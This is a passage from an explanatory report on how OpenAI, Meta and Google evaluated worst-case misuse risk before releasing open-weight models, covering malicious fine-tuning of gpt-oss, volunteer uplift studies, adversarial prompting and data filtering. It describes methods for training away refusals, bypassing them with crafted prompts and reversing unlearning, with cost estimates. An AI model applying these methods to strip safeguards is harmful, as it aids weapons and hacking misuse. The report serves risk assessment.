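Wallace and colleagues also tested the model on five simulated networks called cyber ranges. Unlike a capture-the-flag challenge, which usually isolates one problem, a range requires the model to explore a network and complete a sequence of steps to reach a goal. They rated four of the ranges easy and one medium, and expected a security professional to solve all five.

The training raised the model's score on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it three percentage points below o3. On the cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored zero without help. Wallace and colleagues write that some models succeeded with hints, whereas the model card reports that none did. OpenAI considers a poor score on these exercises strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for independent attacks, but a good score would be weaker evidence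 of danger because the ranges are simpler than real company networks.

The professional score counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A patient attacker may try many more times, so Wallace and colleagues fitted a formula to estimate the effect:

pass@*k* = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α))

Here *k* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α describes how much each further attempt adds. If α is 1, attempts are independent. If it is below 1, failures tend to repeat, so extra attempts help less. For example, if *p* were 5% (an invented figure), 12 attempts would succeed at least once about 46% of the time with an α of 1, but only about 16% of the time with an α of 0.5.

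The researchers estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. How reassuring that is depends on the attack. An attacker can make 367 attempts unnoticed when looking for flaws in a copy of public software, but probably not when trying to stay hidden on a company's live network.

Three other methods of improving the model's performance also failed to bring it up to o3's level. The team trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, let it choose among several possible next steps, and gave it repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues report gains of no more than four percentage points from these methods.

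### Why biology improved and hacking hardly did

In biology, gpt-oss already had much of the knowledge but refused to share some of it, and a browser could supply part of what it lacked. Removing refusals and adding a browser did not help in cybersecurity. The released model never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. The model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, even after training with a browser, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

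Most of gpt-oss's hacking failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools, guessing answers or abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks with tools, so a few hundred hacking exercises were unlikely to fix these problems.

This explanation is convincing for gpt-oss, but it doesn't mean that retraining generally does little to improve hacking ability. Specialised training might do much more for a model that already manages long tasks well. Better software around the same model could also correct some of the mistakes the researchers saw, by keeping track of time, dividing the work and stopping the model from giving up. The researchers used fairly simple software, and they acknowledge that more elaborate systems have improved results elsewhere.

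### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's case for publishing the weights can be set out in five steps:

1. Even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss performs below o3 overall.
2. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity.
3. The retrained gpt-oss is therefore below High too.
4. Existing open-weight models come close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so publishing it adds little.
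5. OpenAI can therefore release it.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed with the third step. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to" the release decision, for which the company also considered threat scenarios and available safeguards.

The second step matters most, because without it the comparison with o3 shows only that one model is weaker than another. It also has the least public evidence behind it, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would make a model High in biology. o3 was probably not far below that threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes it as close. In July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI treated another hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A model slightly weaker than o3 may therefore have had only a small margin of safety.

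The expert baselines offer some support that doesn't depend on o3. The retrained gpt-oss scored 28.2 on ProtocolQA, against 54 for the experts, and 25.7 on TroubleshootingBench, against 36.4. These gaps are meaningful if difficulty with practical laboratory troubleshooting is what stops novices. But the model far exceeded the experts on the long-form questions. On tacit knowledge, it scored below the 80% that experts reached when their most common answers were counted, but above the 63% that marks the 80th percentile of individual experts. Judging whether the model reached the High threshold requires deciding which tests matter most, and OpenAI hasn't explained how it decided.

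In cybersecurity the second step is much safer. OpenAI placed o3 and ChatGPT Agent well below High, and none of the tested models could complete even an easy cyber range unaided, so a modest error in measuring gpt-oss would not have changed the conclusion.

In the fourth step, OpenAI did not retrain the other open-weight models or give them a browser in its internal tests, although it did get past their refusals with specially written prompts. The table therefore compares gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rivals that could probably score higher. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals. The bias makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which works against OpenAI's own conclusion. It also means that the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen scores are not worst-case results for those models.

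The claim that gpt-oss added little holds up better on some tests than on others. Qwen3 Thinking beat the retrained gpt-oss on long-form questions, and Kimi K2 nearly matched it on tacit knowledge. But on TroubleshootingBench, even gpt-oss as shipped beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin. That test comes closest to hands-on laboratory work, and its questions were new. OpenAI claims only that gpt-oss had a close rival on most tests and that no open model was best at everything, which allows for this exception.

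OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison and added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out partway through the work. This timing also made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance, because without Kimi K2 the retrained model would have led on tacit knowledge by seven points instead of about one. Wallace and colleagues warn that small advances from one release to the next can add up to High or Critical capability.

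The paper later put more emphasis on the comparison. The abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, no longer links the results to the release decision and instead concludes that the "net new harm" is limited. It still reports that the retrained model fell short of o3.

### What outside reviewers saw and changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before release. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and they could question the researchers for an hour. The draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model on which the company had rehearsed the procedure. The reviewers helped design the gpt-oss experiment, but they commented before it had produced results.

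OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. METR, which had submitted 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, published its own account in October 2025. OpenAI had asked for proposals that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests and could be carried out within 14 business days, which ruled out long new studies. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

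METR's six urgent requests and OpenAI's responses were:

| Request | OpenAI's response | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and tested all models again | Implemented |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Implemented |
| Show how scores change with more computing per question | Published plots | Implemented |
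| State the attacker's assumed skills, data and computing power | Described the attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported a version with only the refusals removed | Implemented |
| Publish clear criteria for High capability and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but published no thresholds | Partly addressed |

METR paid close attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline. An error there could have affected whether a model counted as High. The review found a problem with the test, and correcting it improved the evidence. The reviewers' concerns also led OpenAI to create TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 fell below the expert baseline too. TroubleshootingBench also produced the clearest evidence that gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, so the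 review strengthened one part of OpenAI's argument and weakened another.

On the sixth request, OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results alongside other evidence. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits recorded in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them. Using judgement is reasonable because no single benchmark measures whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory, but a company can do so and still disclose its thresholds. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how close OpenAI came to withholding gpt-oss.

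OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations outright and gave its reasons in the model card. One reviewer wanted the model to make several attempts and pick the best in every evaluation. OpenAI had already done this in some evaluations and expected little further gain from doing it in the rest. Its cybersecurity results support that expectation, but they come from only one version of the technique and don't rule out gains from more elaborate software.

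Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a large gap. This seems right, since an imperfect test of an important skill is better than none, and the new benchmark made up for some of ProtocolQA's faults.

The third concerned how much open models add when closed ones refuse dangerous questions. A reviewer suggested counting each refusal by a closed model as a failure, then calculating how much an attacker could gain by using an open model for those answers. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its harmless stand-in questions, so the calculation would show little about real malicious tasks. That is a fair point about these tests, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's question. An attacker might well use a hosted model for the innocent-looking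 parts of a project and an open one for the rest.

METR says OpenAI reported adopting nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI may have counted the request that METR considers only partly addressed.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says its conclusions did not change, but it removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The removed reference concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear thresholds, the one issue on which METR remained dissatisfied.

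### What the test could have missed

An attacker with better training data might have done better than OpenAI's team. Wallace and colleagues describe their data as fairly small and incomplete. The hacking exercises covered cryptography well but included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A government agency or a large criminal group could collect such examples, and OpenAI's better training tools would not fully make up for their absence.

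The researchers also did not test whether an attacker could teach the model some of the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered from its original training data. Wallace and colleagues accept that this might yield further gains. But they add that the filtering had no clear effect on the model's biology scores, so restoring the material may bring no quick benefit.

METR also points out that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the improved weights. Someone with bad intentions could then use them without paying for the work. OpenAI's study considered a single well-funded attacker but not an industry that keeps improving the model for its own reasons.

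In the researchers' tests, a browser alone raised the tacit knowledge score in biology by more than eight points, and many failures in cybersecurity came from poor handling of tools and time. These results suggest where tools that improve after release might matter most. Outside programmers work on these problems every day, mostly for harmless purposes.

The tests also covered a narrower range of subjects than the labels suggest. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High in "biological and chemical" capability, but the tests it reports for the retrained model concern biology. The training data included some chemistry, but the published results do not show how well the model could help with a chemical weapon. OpenAI did not retrain gpt-oss to speed up AI research, its third tracked category, because the model was far from High in that category and had already received extensive training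 on similar tasks. It did test that ability in the shipped model and in the version without refusals. OpenAI retrained only the larger model because it reasonably assumed that the smaller one was less capable.

Some scores also have margins of error several percentage points wide, enough to cover many of the differences between models. Nearly all the questions are harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and none of these tests involved observing a novice trying to use the model. An attacker may also prefer a slightly weaker model if it is cheaper and easier to use, and gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor.

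DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released newer open-weight models since the comparison, some of them far better at hacking. This mostly lowers the marginal risk of gpt-oss, since an attacker has better options. But the 2025 results are no reason to think the newer models are safe. OpenAI found that cyber training added little to a model that struggled with long tasks, which is almost no evidence about what it would add to one that completes them easily. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then need new protections.

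### Whether anyone has repeated it

OpenAI has since released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes. TechInformed reports that these models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that sort text according to a safety policy the user supplies. Businesses can adapt them to their own rules and run them on their own computers, according to heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*. It is unclear whether OpenAI repeated malicious fine-tuning for this release. The need was smaller than for a new general-purpose model, because an attacker could already download and retrain the original gpt-oss. OpenAI, which introduced the method, doesn't appear to have published another general-purpose open-weight model since, so it has yet to try the method on a harder case.

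The closest published match comes from Thinking Machines, an American developer outside the six compared here. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst-case capabilities of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company combined this study with its own safety tests and testing by four independent organisations. The internal tests covered both what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. Thinking Machines concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The same comparison is half of OpenAI's argument, and it depends on how dangerous those existing models already are.

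Another American company, Reflection AI, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes evaluations for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as an independent cyber evaluation by the security company Irregular. In the summary, Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Refusal rates are useful to a business choosing a model for its customers, but they don't measure what the model can do once its refusals are trained away. When OpenAI did this to gpt-oss, its score on the long-form biology questions rose from 0 to 62.5.

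## Testing with human volunteers and question sets: Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma

In 2024 Meta tried to measure directly how much people would gain from using Llama 3, by having volunteers attempt tasks with and without it. Malicious fine-tuning does not measure this gain, because people misread correct answers, believe wrong ones, and could often have found the same information with a search engine. Google has relied mainly on question sets for Gemma, and Meta used them for the small open-weight model it released in August 2026.

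### What volunteers and question sets can measure

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model. Both groups normally have internet access, so any difference between them reflects what the model adds to a search engine. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the field, points out that an early study of undergraduates using chatbots had no such comparison. The study therefore couldn't separate the chatbots' contribution from what the students would have found online.

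Studies with volunteers show things that tests of the model alone can't, such as whether a novice asks the right questions, notices a mistake and keeps going after a setback. But these studies are slow and expensive. Researchers can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they have them write a plan or do a harmless substitute task instead. A study also typically covers only one model, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), and a better model may be released before the graders have finished.

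A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, so a developer can run it on every new version and compare the scores with those of other models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of hosted models, explains that the company's multiple-choice weapons questions cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attacker to cause severe harm. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a high score does not show whether anyone could act on the knowledge.

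How reassuring a low score is depends on the reason for it. A model that refuses to answer will score badly even if it has the knowledge. An attacker can also fill some gaps in a model's knowledge by giving it a web browser, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. For Gemini 2.5, Google added open-ended questions and brought in outside testers.

### Llama 3 and the hacking volunteers

Meta described its uplift studies in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper that accompanied a family of open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. For the hacking study, it recruited 62 volunteers from within the company, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 without. Each volunteer attempted one simulated hacking challenge with internet access but no language model, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta measured how many phases of each attack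 they completed, and neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

This result is harder to interpret because everyone worked without the model first. Practice could have made Llama 3 look more helpful than it was, and tiredness could have made it look less helpful. Meta could have addressed both problems by giving half the volunteers the model first. The novices also worked at a technology company, so they may have been more comfortable with computers than the amateurs who matter most in this kind of study.

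Meta also tested whether Llama 3 could hack without a person guiding it. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's paper on its cybersecurity tests, describes a simulated ransomware attack in which the model issued commands on one virtual computer to try to break into another with known weaknesses. The 70-billion-parameter version made 20 attempts and the 405-billion-parameter version made 23. Both were good at finding the services running on the target, but neither broke in. On capture-the-flag challenges, Llama 3 did no better than conventional security tools.

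In a separate test of targeted phishing, the smaller model succeeded in 24% of attempts and the larger in 14%. Llama 3 70B simulated the victim in these conversations and also rated whether the deception had worked, so the figures are weak evidence about how real people would respond.

Meta concluded that Llama 3 did not significantly improve attackers' success compared with the open web. Meta still recommended that companies hosting the model use Llama Guard 3, an optional filter it published with the model.

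### Llama 3 and the planning exercise

Meta gave teams of two six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, connected to web search, software for running code and a library of several hundred relevant scientific papers. By the standards of 2024, this was a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities, and it tested them more fully than a plain chat window would have.

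Specialists scored each plan on four stages of an attack, using measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. They reconciled their judgements through a structured process, and Meta combined the results into one score per plan. The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher than those without it. Meta found the same when it analysed the two model sizes separately, and the chemical and biological scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely or more dangerous.

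Different teams worked with and without the model, so this study did not have the hacking study's ordering problem. But the paper does not mention removing the model's refusals. If Llama 3 declined to help with parts of the plans, the results partly reflect its refusal training, and a team using a version without refusals might have gained more.

### How much a small study can rule out

A result that is "not significant" is one that chance could plausibly explain, which is different from a result of zero. How large an effect could have gone unnoticed depends mainly on the number of participants. Suppose a study has two separate groups of *n* people and a share *p* of each group succeeds. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is approximately:

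margin ≈ 1.96 × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 31 people in each group and half of them succeeding, the margin of error for the difference in success rates is about 25 percentage points. Even if the two groups did equally well, the results would be consistent with the model raising or lowering the success rate by up to 25 points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting the model's effect only if the model raised the success rate from 50% to a little over 80%.

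Smaller effects can matter a great deal when the harm is severe. A model that raised amateurs' success rate from 10% to 20% would double the number of successful attackers, but a study would need about 200 people per group to detect that increase reliably.

Meta's hacking study differed from this simple case in two ways that made it more sensitive. Each volunteer worked both with and without the model, and the study counted completed phases, which gives more information than recording success or failure. But the volunteers' results varied so widely that the study could still detect only large effects. It is good evidence that Llama 3 did not turn novices into competent hackers in one sitting, but it could have missed a smaller benefit.

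Readers cannot make the same estimate for the weapons-planning study. Meta reports that a preliminary study and a statistical calculation showed that its sample was large enough, but it gives neither the number of participants nor the smallest effect the study could have detected. Because people worked in pairs, 60 participants would have produced only 30 plans to compare. Splitting the plans by model or type of weapon leaves even fewer in each comparison, so finding no significant difference there adds little evidence that none exists.

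Other early studies had similar limits. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists one with 45 participants that found no statistically significant uplift. It reports that every study with an internet comparison found an increase in risk, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Several small increases in the same direction could come from a real effect that each study was too small to confirm. The 2026 paper on novice uplift says that some earlier studies had only eight to ten participants and covered short periods. Six hours of planning is weak evidence of what a determined person could do with a model over several months.

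These results also apply only to the models the researchers tested. Llama 3 could not break into a deliberately vulnerable computer in 2024, and current open-weight models are far more capable. Meta would need new studies to make the same case for them.

### Llama 4: adversarial prompts

For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta's model card describes "recurring red teaming exercises", in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour with carefully written prompts. According to the passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Meta worked with specialists and concentrated on three areas: help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; child safety; and help with cyberattacks. Meta used the findings to improve its benchmarks and safety training.

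Adversarial prompting is a better test than just asking a dangerous question, because the testers try to get around a refusal. But it leaves the weights unchanged, so it may miss knowledge that retraining would bring out. The passage doesn't mention retraining, and it is unclear whether Meta tested a retrained Llama 4 elsewhere. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta's listing for one of the models, tells developers to add Llama Guard and two other protective tools, which Meta includes by default in its own demonstrations.

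Meta was more explicit about retraining when it released Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming. It did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta found the model weaker than other open-weight models in the relevant areas and inferred that publishing the weights was safe.

The assumption is weak for open weights, because a malicious user can download a copy that an expert has already retrained. The comparison with other open models supports the argument better, since an attacker has little reason to choose a weaker model. That comparison would be stronger still if Meta had retrained all the models first, because refusals can hide more of one model's ability than another's.

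### Muse Glimmer: scores for one field, inference for two

Meta said the Safety & Preparedness Reports it promised for its most advanced models would also explain each release decision and describe the limitations it had yet to fix. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the hosted model, Meta concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", its own assistant. That conclusion doesn't automatically extend to a model that people can download.

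Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first open-weight Muse model, on 10 August 2026. According to Meta's model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model falls outside the company's framework for frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated its risk "moderate or lower" in all three areas the framework covers.

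Meta tested Glimmer directly only for the chemical and biological rating. For hacking and loss of control, it inferred the rating from Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model with the same rating. This reasoning works if Muse Spark was rated on its lack of dangerous ability, since a weaker model should then be safe too, but not if the rating took into account the hosted service's safeguards, which Glimmer lacks. The card does not specify which was the case. Even a rating based on ability alone would leave some doubt, because a model that is weaker overall could still be better at a particular skill.

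For chemistry and biology, Meta published scores for Glimmer, two open-weight models of similar size and the much stronger Kimi K3:

| Test (score in %) | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Weapons-related biology (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
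| Weapons-related chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Meta concludes that Glimmer is roughly level with models of its size, weaker than larger open-weight ones, and so unlikely to create new threats. The scores support this as a claim about marginal risk, since Kimi K3 beats Glimmer on all six tests, though by less than two points on laboratory procedures. Meta reached the same rating after tests focused on the obstacles that would stop real attackers, but the card gives no scores for those tests.

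Glimmer's 80.2% on ProtocolQA is probably not comparable with the 28.2% that the retrained gpt-oss scored. The original test is multiple-choice, while OpenAI had its models write their own answers.

Meta does not mention testing a retrained version of Glimmer. The model has only 30 billion parameters, so such a test would have taken fairly little compute, and an attacker could also retrain it with little compute.

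### Muse Spark Open: a harder release to justify

When Meta released Glimmer, it also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta released the model on 15 October as Muse Spark Open.

Muse Spark Open needed a stronger safety case than Glimmer because its predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1, had already raised concerns. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) found that the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold before mitigations. The risk of loss of control stayed at "moderate or lower", so the finding concerned the other areas in Meta's framework, hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta then added several layers of protection, judged that they had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area, and released the model.

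Three months later Meta published the weights of the next version, Muse Spark Open. Meta reports that the model met the release thresholds in its framework, and describes the model's safeguards after additional safety training as strong. In the announcement, Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

The announcement does not explain how a successor to a high-risk model could meet the thresholds without the protection of a hosted service. Version 1.2 may be less capable than 1.1 in the dangerous areas, perhaps because Meta removed some of the model's knowledge. Or Meta may have counted the additional safety training as a mitigation, in which case the risk would be acceptable only until someone trained the safeguards away.

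Meta also made retraining easier. On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for fine-tuning the model and training it further with reinforcement learning. PyTorch is a widely used software library for building AI models. Most people will use these tools for ordinary work, such as adapting the model to a company's own software. But good software for reinforcement learning was one of the advantages that OpenAI gave its imagined attacker in the gpt-oss study, and anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open can now get it free. A retraining test would therefore be especially informative for this model, but the announcement does not mention one.

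### Gemma: fewer published tests as the models improved

Google published weapons-related tests for earlier Gemma models. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a multiple-choice test of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge and concludes that the models' knowledge was low. Google also tested the largest Gemma 2 model on capture-the-flag hacking challenges, leaving out those that needed internet access for security reasons. The model did much better on the easier challenges than an earlier Gemma model for programming, but much worse than the hosted Gemini 1.5 Pro.

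For Gemma 3, released in March 2025, Google again used multiple-choice questions about weapons. It wrote the biological, radiological and nuclear questions itself and used a set by outside researchers for chemistry. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the models' knowledge in these areas as "low" but gives no score. Readers can't tell how low it was, what level would have worried Google, or how close the models came to that level.

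Google also measured how often Gemma 3 broke its general safety rules, using many computer-generated hostile requests and human raters, and reports a low rate of violations. Like refusal rates, this result describes the model's behaviour before anyone retrains it.

To justify this lighter testing, Google promises assessments and safety measures "proportionate to the potential risks" and argues that thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about a less capable one. Meta reasoned the same way about Glimmer, and the argument has the same weakness here. A weaker Gemma model probably lacks any dangerous ability that Gemini lacks. But if Gemini has such an ability and Google controls it with hosted safeguards, the Gemini tests provide no such assurance about Gemma, and Google has to test Gemma itself.

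Google tested Gemma 3's knowledge of weapons, an exception to its lighter approach, because the model had improved at science and mathematics. That reason applies even more strongly to Gemma 4. In Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 31-billion-parameter model scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 42.4% for the largest Gemma 3 model. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 80.0%, compared with 29.1%. Yet the report's safety section describes no tests of weapons knowledge or hacking.

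Google tested Gemma for child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models and few violations of its rules, but gives no scores. It ran all these tests without safety filters, which is the right choice for open weights, but it describes no test in which it also removed the refusal training.

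Google also writes that Gemma 4 goes through the same rigorous safety evaluations as its Gemini models. Taken literally, this would include tests for severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a separate document about one hosted model, based on a framework that covers weapons information, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation. Google may have run the same tests on Gemma 4 and left them out of the technical report, but without published results, outsiders can't check whether it did or what it found.

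Some weapons-related scores for Gemma 4 are public because Meta compared Glimmer with it. Gemma 4 31B beat Glimmer on four of the six tests and came within five points of Kimi K3 in virology. These scores show that the tests are practical to run on a model of this size and produce results worth publishing, though they don't show that Gemma 4 is dangerous.

Small size has also become a weaker reason for lighter testing. According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, the Gemma 4 models are meant for hardware ranging from phones to workstations. In June 2026 the 31-billion-parameter model was statistically tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 50 times as many parameters, in a ranking based on people's preferences between anonymous answers. Such preferences are a poor measure of dangerous ability, but Google itself presents Gemma 4 as comparable to much larger models. A small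 model that performs like a large one is also easier for an attacker to retrain and run in private.

### How deep the tests went

Meta and Google have mostly published tests of models that still had their refusal training, with or without filters. For the releases below, neither company documents a test like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. Where a developer did not specify whether filters were on, the depth in the third column is inferred from the test's design.

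| Release | Misuse tests the developer describes | Likely depth | Test of a retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Two uplift studies, hacking challenges, simulated ransomware attack | Without guardrails (inferred) | None described |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Adversarial prompting by specialists | As shipped or without guardrails (unclear) | Unclear |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Chemical and biological question sets; other ratings inferred from Muse Spark | Without guardrails (inferred) | None described |
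| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Tests under Meta's framework | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemma 3, March 2025 | Multiple-choice weapons questions, general safety tests | Without guardrails (inferred) | None described |
| Gemma 4, 2026 | General safety tests only | Without guardrails (documented) | None described |

Meta's tests of Muse Spark Open may have been more thorough than its announcement suggests. The company's framework usually bases risk ratings on a version of the model without safety measures. If Meta followed that practice and used a version without refusal training, the test would resemble the step in OpenAI's study where researchers had removed gpt-oss's refusals but not yet trained it in biology. That would cover the cheapest and most common attack, which is removing refusals, but not an attacker who uses the new training tools to teach the model more about hacking or biology.

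## Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model hacking or biology, which is more work than stopping it from refusing. This suits open-weight models well because every downloaded copy has the same gap in its knowledge, and a downloader can't switch it off.

In the detective-novel example, the developer would leave the 100 novels out of the training data, along with any reviews and plot summaries that reveal their endings. Retraining the unfiltered model recovered 70 endings because most of the 100 were already in its weights. The same retraining would make the filtered model answer just as readily, but most of its answers would be guesses. To do better, an attacker would have to find the novels and train the model on them.

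Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model through unlearning, which is extra training that makes the model worse at a chosen subject. Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, but its effects are easy to reverse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research in which a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning restored the lost ability at negligible cost. Undoing data filtering took orders of magnitude more computing.

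Even harmless training can bring unlearned knowledge back. In an experiment for *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), researchers applied several unlearning methods to a model, then trained each version on 250 million tokens of ordinary material (a token is a word or part of a word). They calculated how much of the removal survived:

kept share = (*W*_B − *W*_250M) / (*W*_B − *W*_0)

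*W*_B is the original model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge, *W*_0 is its accuracy just after the removal, and *W*_250M is its accuracy after the further training. With invented numbers, if unlearning cut accuracy from 60% to 30% and ordinary training raised it to 51%, the model would keep 9/30, or 30%, of the reduction. The unlearning methods in the experiment lost most of their effect after ordinary training. A low score straight after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the removal will last in an open-weight model, since people who download the model will often train it further.

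### Comparing filtered and unfiltered builds

To measure a filter's effect, a developer needs to compare the model with one that is identical except that it was trained on unfiltered data. Without that comparison, a low score could mean that the filter worked or that the model would have been bad at the subject anyway. For example, the developers of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Researchers later improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed if it had been trained on them from the start, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

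The developer can run the same tests on the filtered and unfiltered builds. Comparing their results in the hazardous subject shows what knowledge the filter removed, and comparing them in neighbouring subjects shows what else was lost. The developer then retrains the filtered build on the missing material and records how much training it needs to match the unfiltered one. If that takes only an afternoon, the filter provides very little protection.

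Training a large model twice, with and without filtering, is expensive, so most careful comparisons use small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering hurt performance on the removed subject more in larger models. This trend is encouraging, but it may not hold for the largest open-weight models, which now have more than a thousand times as many parameters.

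### How much retraining a filtered model can withstand

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Its filter first flagged documents that contained suspicious keywords, then checked them with a small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Casper and colleagues report that this kind of filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

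The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material they had missed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the models, which had 6.9 billion parameters each, were still resistant after 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text. Protections added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

It is still a cheap attack in computing terms. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in training is:

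*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For 6.9 billion parameters and 300 million tokens, *C* is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 processor running at 40% of its rated speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would finish in about nine hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost less than $20. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what an attacker with a seven-figure budget, like the one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, could do. Finding enough relevant text may be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing, because 300 million tokens is the length of more than 2,000 books.

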